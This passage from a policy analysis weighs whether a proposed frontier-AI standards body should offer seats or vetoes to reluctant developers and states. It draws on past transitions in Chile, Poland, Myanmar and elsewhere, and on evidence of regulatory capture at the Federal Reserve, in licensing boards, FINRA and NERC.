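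The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI raises a different problem, because its first round will probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, and companies that haven't been invited aren't holding out. 李 reports that after the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. It is unclear whether Meta would want to join later, or on what terms the three companies would admit it.

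Meta's membership matters more to the founders the closer its models are to the frontier. If its models are well behind, the founders lose little by leaving Meta out, and agreement is easier without it. If they catch up, Meta could undercut the members by releasing models sooner, because it wouldn't have to meet the standards. Including open-weight developers also matters because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes testing before release especially valuable. But those developers would have reason to fear standards written by companies that sell access to closed models. A reserved seat for open-weight developers as a class might reassure them, and the founders would give up much less than if they granted a veto.

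Some smaller developers are already asking for a say. In September the head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules and who gets to participate, not over whether AI needs guardrails. Cohere had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but its objection is the kind a seat can address, unlike Zuckerberg's reported worry about losing a month to China.

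### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

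In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. But the declaration contains no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak. The declaration created no organization with a board, so Macron had no seats or vetoes to offer the absentees.

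Their absence is therefore weak evidence about guaranteed roles. It doesn't show whether the four would have joined if they had been offered a veto, or even that they dislike commitments of this kind. Google had signed the White House accord in September. By early December, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Microsoft signed in Paris but not at the White House, while Google signed at the White House but not in Paris. When a pledge places little burden on a company, whether it signs may depend mostly on who is hosting and what else it wants from them.

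The two absent governments had clearer reasons to wait. On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and argued that the United States was leading by a lot (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A government that expects to keep its lead gains little from common standards written elsewhere. China already had its own AI organization. Cohere did sign in Paris, although it had no guaranteed role there either. Its complaint in September may have been about being shut out of the drafting, and an open declaration doesn't exclude companies in the same way.

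### Inducements other than seats

Founders can also make staying out less attractive. The developer in the earlier example values staying out at 10 and ordinary membership at 8. If governments closed some of their markets to non-members and this reduced the value of staying out to 7, the developer would join without a veto, and the other members could still make every decision without its consent. Where this is possible, it is better for the other members than offering a guaranteed role.

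The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual model for bringing holdouts into a treaty. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could not take over the market. Every UN member eventually joined. But trade restrictions were not enough for China and India, which joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund to help pay for the change. Developing countries also got half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. This guaranteed share came with money and gave no single country a veto. Frontier AI may also lack the affordable substitutes that existed for the chemicals.

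Individual countries can set conditions for access to their own markets. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans for six safety and security duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate there, with a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*. The government has not set a date for the legislation. A developer could leave a market of Australia's size without losing much of its revenue, so such conditions would put more pressure on developers if several large markets adopted them. An AI body could help by writing rules for its members to apply at home.

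The threat of direct regulation affects companies in a similar way. If the alternative is government regulation rather than no rules, companies may find an industry-run body attractive by comparison. The American government showed its power over Anthropic in June, but a threat works only if companies believe it. When Trump signed the September accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Rugaber and colleagues reported. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine. Until a binding accord seems likely, a company that dislikes a proposed regulator can expect to do fairly well without one.

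A law can also make membership compulsory, as US law does for stockbrokers. A developer then has no legal way to stay out, short of leaving the market or giving up frontier models, so it doesn't need the offer of a seat to make it join. But it can still lobby against the law before it passes, as Meta and Nvidia appear to have done with the draft order. Offering a seat would then be a way to get the company to accept the law, or at least stay silent about it. Congress would have to judge whether that justified giving up a share of the votes. It could instead offer a smaller concession that directly addresses a fear of delay, such as a deadline after which a model may go on sale even if testers haven't finished.

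None of this would work nearly as well on the United States or China. Both have huge home markets, and no government can threaten to regulate them. The other countries might have to offer a veto or weaken the obligations to get either to join. The two could also bargain with each other. The United States controls access to chips that Chinese developers want, and China might accept inspections more readily in return for chips than for a vote.

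## What happened when outgoing rulers kept seats and vetoes?

A guarantee that helps establish a new political order can outlast the reason for granting it. The best evidence comes from countries where dictators or ruling minorities negotiated their exit from power and kept seats, vetoes or both. In the six cases below, two guarantees ended within about two and a half years, and one is still in force.

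| Country | What the old rulers kept | What removing it took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, from 1990 | Nine appointed senators, Senate seats for life for former presidents, half the votes on a security council | Three-fifths or two-thirds of both chambers | Congress abolished the seats in 2005, with effect from March 2006 |
| Poland, from 1989 | 299 of 460 seats in the lower house | Nothing, since the deal covered one election | Free election in October 1991 |
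| Myanmar, from 2011 | A quarter of the seats in each chamber, three ministries | More than 75% of parliament, then a referendum | It has not ended; the army took full power in 2021 |
| South Africa, from 1994 | Cabinet posts for parties with enough seats | Nothing, since the arrangement expired in 1999 | The National Party left in 1996 |
| Indonesia, from 1999 | 38 of 500 seats in the lower house | A constitutional amendment | No seats from 2004 |
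| Zimbabwe, from 1980 | 20 of 100 seats in the lower house | A unanimous vote for seven years, then 70 votes | Parliament abolished the seats in 1987 |

### Chile's appointed senators

General Augusto Pinochet, who seized power in Chile in 1973, left the presidency in 1990 under a constitution his government had written. Albertus and Menaldo (2018), in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, recount that a commission drafted it largely in secret and voters approved it in a 1980 plebiscite, under a state of emergency and with no organized opposition. The constitution scheduled a second plebiscite for 1988 on whether Pinochet should have another term. About 55% voted against, and before leaving office the government changed parts of the constitution to protect itself.

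Nine senators were to be appointed for eight-year terms. The National Security Council chose four from among former commanders of the armed forces and police, the Supreme Court chose three, and the president chose two. Albertus and Menaldo put the unelected share of the Senate at more than 25%, which fits the 26 elected seats in the original text. The 1989 changes raised the elected seats to 38, which cut the appointees' share to 19% (9 of 47). The appointees still decided who controlled the chamber. The Concertación, the coalition that had opposed Pinochet, won 22 of the 38 elected seats in 1989, but the appointees joined the right's 16 elected senators to give it 25 votes.

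The electoral system also protected the right. Each district elected two members, and a coalition won both seats only if it had more than twice the votes of the runner-up. In 1989 the right won 40% of the seats in the lower house with 34.2% of the votes. Constitutional amendments needed three-fifths of each chamber, or two-thirds for the most protected parts. Even if there had been no appointed senators, the Concertación's 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats would have been one short of three-fifths.

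The armed forces also kept power outside Congress. Their commanders held half the votes on the National Security Council, and the president could not dismiss a commander without the council's agreement. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998. In May 1993, while prosecutors were examining army payments to Pinochet's son, soldiers in combat gear gathered at army headquarters near the presidential palace. The armed forces received 10% of the state copper company's export revenue, and by law their budget could not fall in real terms.

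The appointed seats ended partly because they had stopped helping the right. Presidents from the Concertación began to choose some of the appointees, and by 1998 the Senate was evenly split. Albertus and Menaldo argue that the right could see the balance shifting further against it. Chile also went through a recession in 1998 and 1999, and Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998 weakened the old guard. The right gave up the appointees in return for concessions that included stronger powers for the minority in Congress to investigate the government.

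The reform became law on 26 August 2005, according to Cumplido Cereceda's *Reforma constitucional en Chile*. MercoPress (2005) reported that it ended appointed and lifelong seats from March 2006, made the National Security Council advisory and let the president remove commanders. The other protections lasted longer. Congress replaced the electoral system in 2015 and repealed the copper law in 2019. The constitution, heavily amended, is still in force because voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

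### Poland's reserved majority

Poland's Communists reserved a much larger share of seats and lost power within months. In early 1989 they negotiated with Solidarity, a trade union movement they had banned under martial law. Solidarity wanted legal status, while the government hoped to share responsibility for the country's troubles, according to Przystanek Historia's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism*. The Communists offered a new Senate with 100 freely elected members, and in return Solidarity promised to support an austerity program and not to strike, EBSCO reports.

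The Communists and their allies would have 299 of the 460 seats (65%) in the lower house, the Sejm, with 264 in local districts and 35 on a national list. Of the district seats, the Communist Party got 157, two allied parties together got 91, and small Christian groups got 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). Including its share of the national list, the party had 173 seats, just under 38% of the house.

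Solidarity won all 161 Sejm seats it could contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Communist leaders called the vote "a bitter lesson" the next day, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of the Central Committee Secretariat Meeting* (1989). Candidates on the national list had no opponents but still needed half the votes. Voters crossed out so many names that only two of the 35 candidates got them. The election law had no procedure for filling the other 33 seats, and the Communists needed Solidarity's help to fill them even though the deal had guaranteed them those seats. The government changed the law between the two rounds of voting, with Solidarity's consent, according to IPN's *The elections of 4 June 1989*.

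The Senate limited what the reserved seats could do. Overriding a Senate veto took two-thirds of the Sejm, or 307 votes if everyone attended, and the Communists and their allies had 299. The decisive weakness was that 103 of the 299 seats belonged to two allied parties with interests of their own. The Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power* describes how members of these parties began to talk of refusing to support a Communist for prime minister or president. In August both parties joined Solidarity, forming a clear majority of 264 votes, and together they made Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity prime minister.

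The presidency was supposed to be another safeguard for the Communists. In July, the two chambers together elected the party's leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, with one vote more than necessary, and only because several Solidarity members stayed away or spoiled their ballots. Opposition leaders feared that shutting the party out completely would provoke hardliners or Poland's Warsaw Pact neighbors to use force. For the same reason, Mazowiecki's government left the defense and interior ministries to Communists until mid-1990. Jaruzelski stepped down that December, after Lech Wałęsa won a popular election for president. The free parliamentary election of October 1991 ended the reserved seats.

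Kaminski (1999) argues in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* that Poland's Communist party agreed to the election because it overestimated its support, and that both sides would have accepted a different voting system. If so, Poland is an awkward model for other negotiations, since the guarantee made an election acceptable to the Communists partly because they misjudged its value.

### Myanmar's quarter of the seats

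Myanmar's generals wrote a constitution in 2008 and moved to partly civilian government in 2011. The commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of the members of each chamber (166 of 664 in total) and chooses the ministers of defense, home affairs and border affairs. An amendment needs the votes of more than 75% of all members, so the military's quarter is exactly the share it needs to block one, as Albertus and Menaldo note, even if every elected member votes in favor. Changes to the most protected provisions, including those that reserve the military's seats, also need the approval of more than half of all eligible voters in a referendum.

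The opposition National League for Democracy was still able to form a government under this veto after winning the 2015 election in a landslide. The constitution barred its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency because her children are British citizens, so parliament created a new post for her, state counsellor, by ordinary law. The military's members objected but lacked the votes to stop it. In 2020 the League proposed reducing the military's share of seats to 15% after that year's election, then to 10% and 5% after the next two. The military's members blocked the proposal.

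The League won another landslide in November 2020. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, the army arrested Suu Kyi and the president. It alleged widespread electoral fraud, which observers did not find. The military's reserved roles then made the coup look legal. The military's members of parliament had chosen one of the vice-presidents, a former general. He became acting president, declared a state of emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

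The military's veto was under no immediate threat when the generals staged the coup, because the League had no way to remove it. Min Aung Hlaing was approaching retirement age, and the military's party had just lost badly for the second time. A veto over constitutional changes could not give the generals the presidency or stop an elected government from becoming more popular than they were. They controlled the troops, the police and two large business groups, so they did not have to accept the results of their own system.

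### South Africa's government of national unity

South Africa's National Party, which had run the apartheid system of white rule, still controlled the army and police when it negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC). The interim constitution of 1993 set up a government of national unity for up to five years. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim cabinet posts, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. In April 1994, in the first election open to all races, the National Party won 82 seats, two more than it needed to name a deputy president. Its leader, F. W. de Klerk, took the post.

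South Africa's interim constitution asked the cabinet to work in a spirit of seeking consensus while also considering the need for effective government. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) describes a stronger rule and says the cabinet was to decide by consensus. The ANC held most of the cabinet posts and could go ahead without the National Party's agreement.

The National Party had more influence over the permanent constitution, mainly through what it had secured before the election. The two houses of parliament, sitting together, had to adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. The ANC had 312 of the 490 members, 15 short of that majority, while the National Party's 99 could not block a text alone. But the parties had agreed in 1993 on 34 principles that the constitution had to follow, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it did. The court rejected the first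 version in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December. This arrangement protected the minority without giving any party a permanent veto.

South Africa's Constitutional Assembly adopted the first version of the permanent constitution on 8 May 1996, with no power sharing after 1999. The next day de Klerk announced that the National Party would leave the government, three years before its guaranteed place expired. The party expected to do better in opposition, but its share of the vote fell from 20% in 1994 to 7% in 1999, and it dissolved in 2005.

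White South Africans kept their economic position long after the National Party left the cabinet. The transition deal protected the jobs of civil servants, soldiers and police, whose senior ranks were mostly white. The permanent constitution also protects property. A Daily Maverick discussion of Albertus and Menaldo's work notes that white owners still hold most of the arable land, but finds that the pair's model does not fit South Africa precisely.

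Mobile wealth may also have made the transition easier. *Political transition in a small open economy* (Bedasso, 2014) models how the threat of moving capital abroad can make democracy less frightening to a rich minority. A new government that knows heavy taxes would drive money out of the country has a reason to keep them moderate, and the rich know this. In the model, inequality must also be low enough that poorer voters would rather accept less redistribution than lose the capital. The threat does not depend on seats in parliament, so it remains after reserved seats expire.

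### Seats that shrank or ran out

Indonesia's military gave up its seats in stages. Under President Suharto it had 100 of the 500 seats in the lower house. That number fell to 75 in 1997, 38 in 1999 and zero in 2004. The military could not block constitutional amendments by itself, and an amendment in 2002 required voters to elect every member. But the army kept some political influence. It kept its regional commands, which reach down to the villages, and for years it ran its own businesses. In 2025 parliament expanded the list of civilian agencies in which serving officers may work.

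In Zimbabwe, the agreement that ended white rule gave white voters, a few percent of the population, 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house. For the first seven years, only a unanimous vote could remove those seats, so any one white member could block their removal. The white members were too few to block changes to most other parts of the constitution, which needed only 70 votes. When the seven years ended in 1987, parliament promptly abolished the seats.

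The agreement also protected landowners from compulsory purchase on unfavorable terms for ten years, and white farmers kept much of the best farmland after losing their seats. But from 2000, the government and its supporters seized most of this land, often violently. Land is a weaker form of outside power than an army or money that can leave the country, because its owners cannot take it with them.

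### Constitutions written by outgoing rulers

A few well-known cases may be unusual, but Albertus and Menaldo's book covers 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66%, the new democracy started under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. This category is broader than reserved seats because it also includes constitutions that protect former rulers through electoral rules, supermajority requirements or immunity from prosecution.

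They measured redistribution by comparing changes within countries over time, while allowing for worldwide trends. Government spending was lower by 1.8% of GDP in democracies with an inherited constitution than in other democracies. Social spending was lower by 0.5% of GDP, and revenue from taxes on income, profits and capital gains was lower by 0.6% of GDP. The government spending data start in 1950 and the other two series in the 1970s. An earlier article by Albertus and Menaldo (2013), using data for 1972–2008, found that democracy increased redistribution only where the old elite was politically weak during the transition, for example because it faced revolutionary pressure.

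These effects are meaningful but modest, and the comparison with dictatorship is less certain. In the book's basic model, total government spending falls by 0.9% of GDP when a country moves from dictatorship to democracy with an inherited constitution. When Albertus and Menaldo account for the type of previous dictatorship, spending rises by 3.4%. The figures give more support to the view that inherited constitutions hold back redistribution than to the stronger view that old elites do as well under them as they did under dictatorship.

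The 2014 article examined whether the last ruler before each of 113 transitions from 1875 to 2004 went into exile, went to prison or died violently within a year of leaving office. New governments or their supporters punished 5 of the 54 rulers who left under an inherited constitution (9%) and 14 of the other 59 (24%). The article prints these shares as 4% and 12% because it divides both counts by all 113 rulers. Its basic statistical model estimates that an inherited constitution reduced the risk by 15 percentage points, which matches the gap between the corrected shares.

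The one-year limit leaves out some important cases. South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan counts as unpunished although a court sentenced him to death in 1996, eight years after he left office, and the government pardoned him the following year. Pinochet's arrest in London does not count either. The list also includes William Gladstone, the British prime minister, because it treats Britain as undemocratic before 1885.

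It is harder to show that the constitutions themselves protected anyone. A ruler strong enough to dictate a constitution may also be strong enough to avoid prison without one. Albertus and Menaldo try to separate the constitution's effect from the ruler's strength by using the state's capacity and the legislature's strength before the transition to predict which rulers would leave a constitution behind. This works only if those factors affect punishment solely through the constitution, which is doubtful. A capable police force full of old loyalists, for example, could protect a former dictator directly.

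By 2006, democracies had amended or replaced 50 of the 80 inherited constitutions, 8 had ended when democracy collapsed, and 22 remained unchanged. But many of the amendments were minor, and some helped the old elite. Albertus and Menaldo count 26 replacements and only 12 cases of major amendments that reduced the old elite's advantages. Some of their judgments are questionable. For example, they list no such amendment for Indonesia, although a 2002 amendment abolished the military's seats.

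The death of the former dictator made change more likely, raising its estimated rate by 156%. Albertus and Menaldo suggest that allies of the old regime find it harder to coordinate once their leader has died, and that the next generation has less to fear from prosecution. A sharp economic slowdown also made change more likely, but only if the dictator was already dead. Chile fits this pattern only loosely, because Pinochet was still alive when Congress passed the 2005 reform, though he was in legal trouble and losing allies. He died in December 2006.

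### Do pacts help or harm democracy?

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski gave the classic explanation of why guarantees might be necessary. Reformers inside a dictatorship can side with its hardliners or make a deal with moderates in the opposition. They will choose the deal only if they expect to keep some influence afterwards, which the moderates can offer through institutions that protect the reformers. Without such protection, the reformers stay with the hardliners and the dictatorship survives.

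The political scientist Barbara Geddes doubted that pacts explain most transitions, because nobody can enforce them once the old rulers have left. Albertus and Menaldo reply that a constitution can be partly self-enforcing. Replacing it requires a broad coalition to agree on an alternative, and an open breach gives the army and other old elites a clear signal to act together. If a new government ignores one part of the constitution, other groups also worry about their own protections.

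Critics of pacts worry about what happens when the guarantees hold. Terry Lynn Karl argued in *Dilemmas of Democratization in Latin America* (1990) that pacts can build a conservative bias into a new democracy and block later social and economic reform. In Venezuela, for example, the main parties agreed in 1958 to share power and left out the Communists. Karl's criticism is harder to dismiss because she also thought that Latin America's more stable democracies had mostly come from deals with the old elite. Valenzuela objects that democracy remains incomplete as long as the former rulers can overrule elected officials.

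The cases partly support both sides. In Chile, South Africa and Poland, guarantees accompanied a largely peaceful handover, and the seats later disappeared. But Chile's elected majority could not change important parts of the constitution for 15 years, and in Myanmar the second transition never happened. The evidence that pacts freeze inequality is weaker. Chile and South Africa were very unequal before their transitions, and a difference of half a percent of GDP in social spending could explain only a small part of the inequality that remained.

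Nobody can observe what would have happened without the guarantees. Kennedy (2002) describes critics who think Solidarity compromised too early, because the Communist system would have crumbled further if the opposition had waited. The critics know in hindsight that the Soviet Union did not intervene, but Kennedy objects that they overlook the danger of violence, since nobody at the negotiations knew how the neighboring Communist governments would react.

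Cases in which a dictator refuses to leave because no guarantee is credible are even harder to count, because no transition takes place and datasets of transitions omit them. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya refused to step down in 2011, and rebels killed him that October. A credible promise of safety might have persuaded him to go, or he might have fought on anyway. Studies that compare only completed transitions can therefore measure the later drawbacks of guarantees more easily than their main benefit, which is persuading rulers to leave.

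Guarantees are not always necessary, though. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina's generals had too little support to bargain for much, and they left power the following year without a comparable deal. The new government put the junta's leaders on trial, and democracy survived several army rebellions, although a later president pardoned the convicted officers.

### Power outside the institution

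The formal length of a guarantee does not explain these outcomes very well. Outgoing rulers who are strong enough can refuse an end date, so a short guarantee may reflect their weakness rather than cause their quick exit. The Polish Communists accepted a guarantee for one election, while Myanmar's generals wrote their own terms and set no end date.

A better guide to the outcome is whether the outgoing rulers also kept force or money that the new institutions did not control. Myanmar's army had both and used force when elections went against it. Chile's army had a protected commander and its own copper revenue, and its privileges shrank slowly. Poland's Communists formally controlled the army and police in 1989, but without Soviet support they were unwilling to use them again, and their allies in parliament soon left them. South Africa's National Party had little hold over the armed forces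 once it left government, but many of its voters kept their private wealth and much of the influence that came with it.

Outgoing rulers' power outside an institution predicts whether they keep their privileges better than it predicts whether they keep their seats. Indonesia's army gave up all its seats, perhaps because it no longer needed them to protect itself, but it kept a role in politics. This pattern comes from only six cases and has not been tested, and power outside an institution is harder to measure than votes inside it.

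A frontier developer that lost its reserved seat on an AI body would still have its models, chips and staff, unless the body had gained some control over them, such as the right to inspect data centers or stop a training run. A leading state would also still have its army and intelligence services.

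## Do industry seats on a regulator entrench the companies that hold them?

A frontier developer with a seat on an AI body may use it to gain further advantages. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, argued that companies often welcome regulation because it can shield them from competition. But capture doesn't always entrench particular companies. A regulator that was equally lenient with every developer would endanger the public without favoring any of them. Strict regulation could also favor the largest developers, because they can most easily afford to comply.

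### How a seat becomes an advantage

If the members of an AI standards body could decide which developers count as "frontier", they could raise a small rival's costs by classifying it as one, although that would also give it a vote. They would benefit most if the rules also applied to companies without a vote.

Members could also write rules that they can meet more easily than their competitors can. If a set of safety tests cost $20 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. The tests could still be worthwhile, since a cheap model can be dangerous too. But a large developer might support them partly because they hurt smaller ones, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was a motive.

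A seat may give its holder an early look at rivals' models. In the self-regulatory organization that Thomas proposes, staff would test models before release, including models that a developer uses only internally. A developer that disputed the result could eventually appeal to the board, which would include people elected by its competitors. The case file might show what an unreleased model can do. Even without those details, competitors would find it useful to know that a rival's launch faced a two-month delay.

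Lenient enforcement helps companies with allies on the board more than companies without them. Companies may not need many seats of their own if they can influence who fills the independent ones.

### Bankers on the Federal Reserve's boards

The best measurements come from American banking. Each of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks, which supervise many of the country's banks, has nine directors. Member banks elect three bankers (Class A) and three people from outside banking to represent the public (Class B). The Fed's Board of Governors appoints three more public representatives (Class C).

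Bankers got seats on the boards of the regional Federal Reserve Banks as part of a bargain. Congress needed commercial banks' expertise and money to start the Federal Reserve, and the banks invested tens of millions of dollars in gold, according to the Richmond Fed. More than a century later, the banks still elect six of the nine directors on each board.

Investors seem to expect a bank to benefit when one of its bankers wins a seat on the board of a Federal Reserve Bank. *Good News for Some Banks* (Adams, 2017) examined the share prices of directors' employers around elections and appointments between 1990 and 2009. Over 104 elections of bankers, the employer's share price rose by an average of 0.99% more than the market's general movement would predict. For directors from outside banking, it fell by an average of 0.57%. The gain for banks was larger at the New York Fed and during the financial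 crisis, when information and lenient treatment would have been especially valuable.

A rise in a bank's share price shows only what investors expected the bank to receive, so Adams also looked at directors' purchases of shares in their own companies. The market reacted 1.3% more favorably to a banker's purchases when that banker was on a Fed board than when the same person was not. Other directors' purchases showed no such difference. This suggests investors thought the bankers had learned something useful. Minutes of 263 meetings at the New York Fed fit that explanation, because bankers were more likely to attend when staff were presenting a report on the financial sector.

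The evidence on enforcement is weaker. Banks were less likely to receive a severe penalty from the Fed while one of their people was a Fed director. But when Adams used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the seat from the effect of the kind of bank that wins one, banks with directors received more penalties overall, mostly mild ones. They may have taken more risks because they expected leniency. Adams calls this evidence suggestive.

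Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019), in *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?*, studied risk at American bank holding companies from 2001 to 2013. Deposit insurance implicitly subsidizes a bank's shareholders, because they keep the profits if a gamble pays off, while the insurer covers many of the losses if the bank fails. Supervisors can limit the subsidy by making riskier banks borrow less. When a bank gained a board member with experience as a Federal Reserve director or advisory council member, the estimated value of its subsidy rose by an average of 17%.

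Fed directors may not take part in decisions about supervising individual banks, so any favorable treatment must come indirectly, perhaps through personal relationships with Fed officials. Lim and colleagues do not claim to prove that the connections caused the change. Their measure also includes former directors and members of advisory councils, so it does not isolate the effect of holding a current seat. If the effect is real, barring members from voting on their own cases is not enough to prevent it.

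*Banking on trust* (Cooper, 2024) compared banks whose managers sat on Fed boards in 2023 with similar banks that had no such connection, and found little sign that their capital or borrowing differed. But the study covered only 70 banks over a short period, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the best-known recent case, Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank, won a contested election in 2018 to the board of the San Francisco Fed, the bank's main supervisor. He was still a director when the bank failed in March 2023. Adams argued in *A Directorship at a Federal Reserve Bank Is Good News for Banks* (ProMarket, 2023) that the failure strengthened the case against such seats. Becker's seat looked bad, but one failure can't show that it made supervisors more lenient.

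Together, these studies provide fairly good evidence that a seat gives a bank useful information, and weaker evidence that it makes the regulator treat the bank more leniently. AI developers could gain more from information than banks do, because there are few developers and each one's plans matter to the others.

### When the profession holds the majority

Bankers hold only a third of the seats on a Fed board. American licensing boards, which decide who may work as a dentist, a nurse or a hairdresser, usually reserve a majority for people in the profession. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, checked the membership rules of all 1,790 state boards and found that state law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of members who currently work in a profession the board licenses. About 78% of the boards can write binding rules.

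The professions' control is greater in practice than on paper. Allensworth read some boards' websites and minutes and found public members who were often absent, public seats that stayed empty, and rules that barred public members from voting.

The survey is mainly useful for showing how common it is for a profession to regulate itself with little supervision. Its count of seats does not measure harm. Economists estimate that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year through higher prices, but that figure covers all licensing, and some of the cost would remain if the public ran every board. Allensworth's later book, *The Licensing Racket*, reports poor enforcement as well as restricted markets, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. A board can thus be strict with people who want to enter a profession and lenient with those already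 in it. In AI, that combination would protect the leading developers from competition without making their models safer.

### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics think it is too soft on stockbrokers despite its public majority. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerage firms ahead of investors (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has argued that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules properly.

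The most specific complaint is about a rule that lets FINRA label a firm "restricted" if the firm or its brokers have a serious record of misconduct. FINRA can require a restricted firm to set money aside for customers who win claims against it. The label has been supposed to appear in FINRA's public database since June 2023. Rozen (2024) reported in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* that a search by SLCG Economic Consulting nine months later found no firm with the label. According to Kahn, SLCG found no labels in the first year and thought that at least 13 firms deserved one.

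The rule may still have worked without FINRA designating any firm. FINRA said in *Regulatory Notice 21-34* that it wanted firms to avoid the designation by improving. In 2022 it gave firms at risk 30 days to dismiss brokers with bad records, and some did. SLCG also often provides expert witnesses for investors who sue brokers, and it had to judge firms from public records because FINRA does not publish its exact threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether FINRA was lenient with the 13 firms or the firms never met the test.

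FINRA's rule on risky broker-dealers seems to matter mostly to smaller firms. Longo reports in *Finra's Risky Broker-Dealer Rule Has Significant Gaps, PIABA President Says* that 1.3% of small firms and 2.5% of mid-size firms met the preliminary criteria in FINRA's 2019 data, but no large firm did. Large firms may have cleaner records for their size, or the criteria may be too generous to them.

In June 2026, FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York firm with nine brokers, over churning, or excessive trading in customers' accounts to earn commissions. But the firm was already "dead in the water", according to *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (Kelly, 2026), so the case is little evidence of how FINRA would treat a major firm.

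FINRA can lose one small firm among thousands with little effect, but an AI regulator would rarely face so easy a case. A body with a dozen members would have to discipline companies that supply much of its expertise, and expelling one could remove a leading model from the market. Thomas expects competition to help, because each developer wants its rivals to face scrutiny and some company will always gain from enforcing a given rule. That is plausible when only one developer has broken the rule, but if several have, each has a reason not to push for enforcement against the others.

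### When industry expertise helps

The strongest argument for industry seats is that regulators need people who understand the technology. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, shows how much an industry can contribute without board seats. NERC's trustees must be independent of the power companies, but industry experts draft the standards and the industry votes on them before they go to the trustees and then to the government supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

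NERC's standards were voluntary until after the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that utilities had violated several of the standards, and in 2005 Congress allowed FERC to make them mandatory. The new system could produce standards quickly under pressure. After gunmen damaged a substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

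It was much slower to protect power plants against cold. After freezing weather caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended better winter preparations. There was still no compulsory standard for winterizing power plants ten years later, when a worse storm left millions of Texans without electricity and killed more than 200 people. Failures in the gas supply, which NERC does not regulate, also contributed. The industry evidently had the expertise to write a standard in both cases, but the supervisor set a short deadline only in the first.

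NERC is less informative about entrenchment because many power companies have local monopolies and so have little reason to use a safety standard against a competitor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

Thomas would copy a NERC committee on which technical experts from industry can report new risks directly to the board. Each AI developer would name a safety officer, and these officers would form a committee across companies. They might also need a license from the regulator, which would give them professional standing independent of their employers. The committee would give the regulator expertise without adding industry votes.

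The American nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example of self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it greatly improved safety, partly because the operators knew that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them and partly because a government regulator backed it. AI developers have a similar shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they also compete to release new models every few months, a pressure that nuclear operators did not face.

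Industry self-regulation can work poorly without a government regulator or penalties. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster in India. In the program's early years, its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could have the same weakness, since its founders have announced no means of enforcement.

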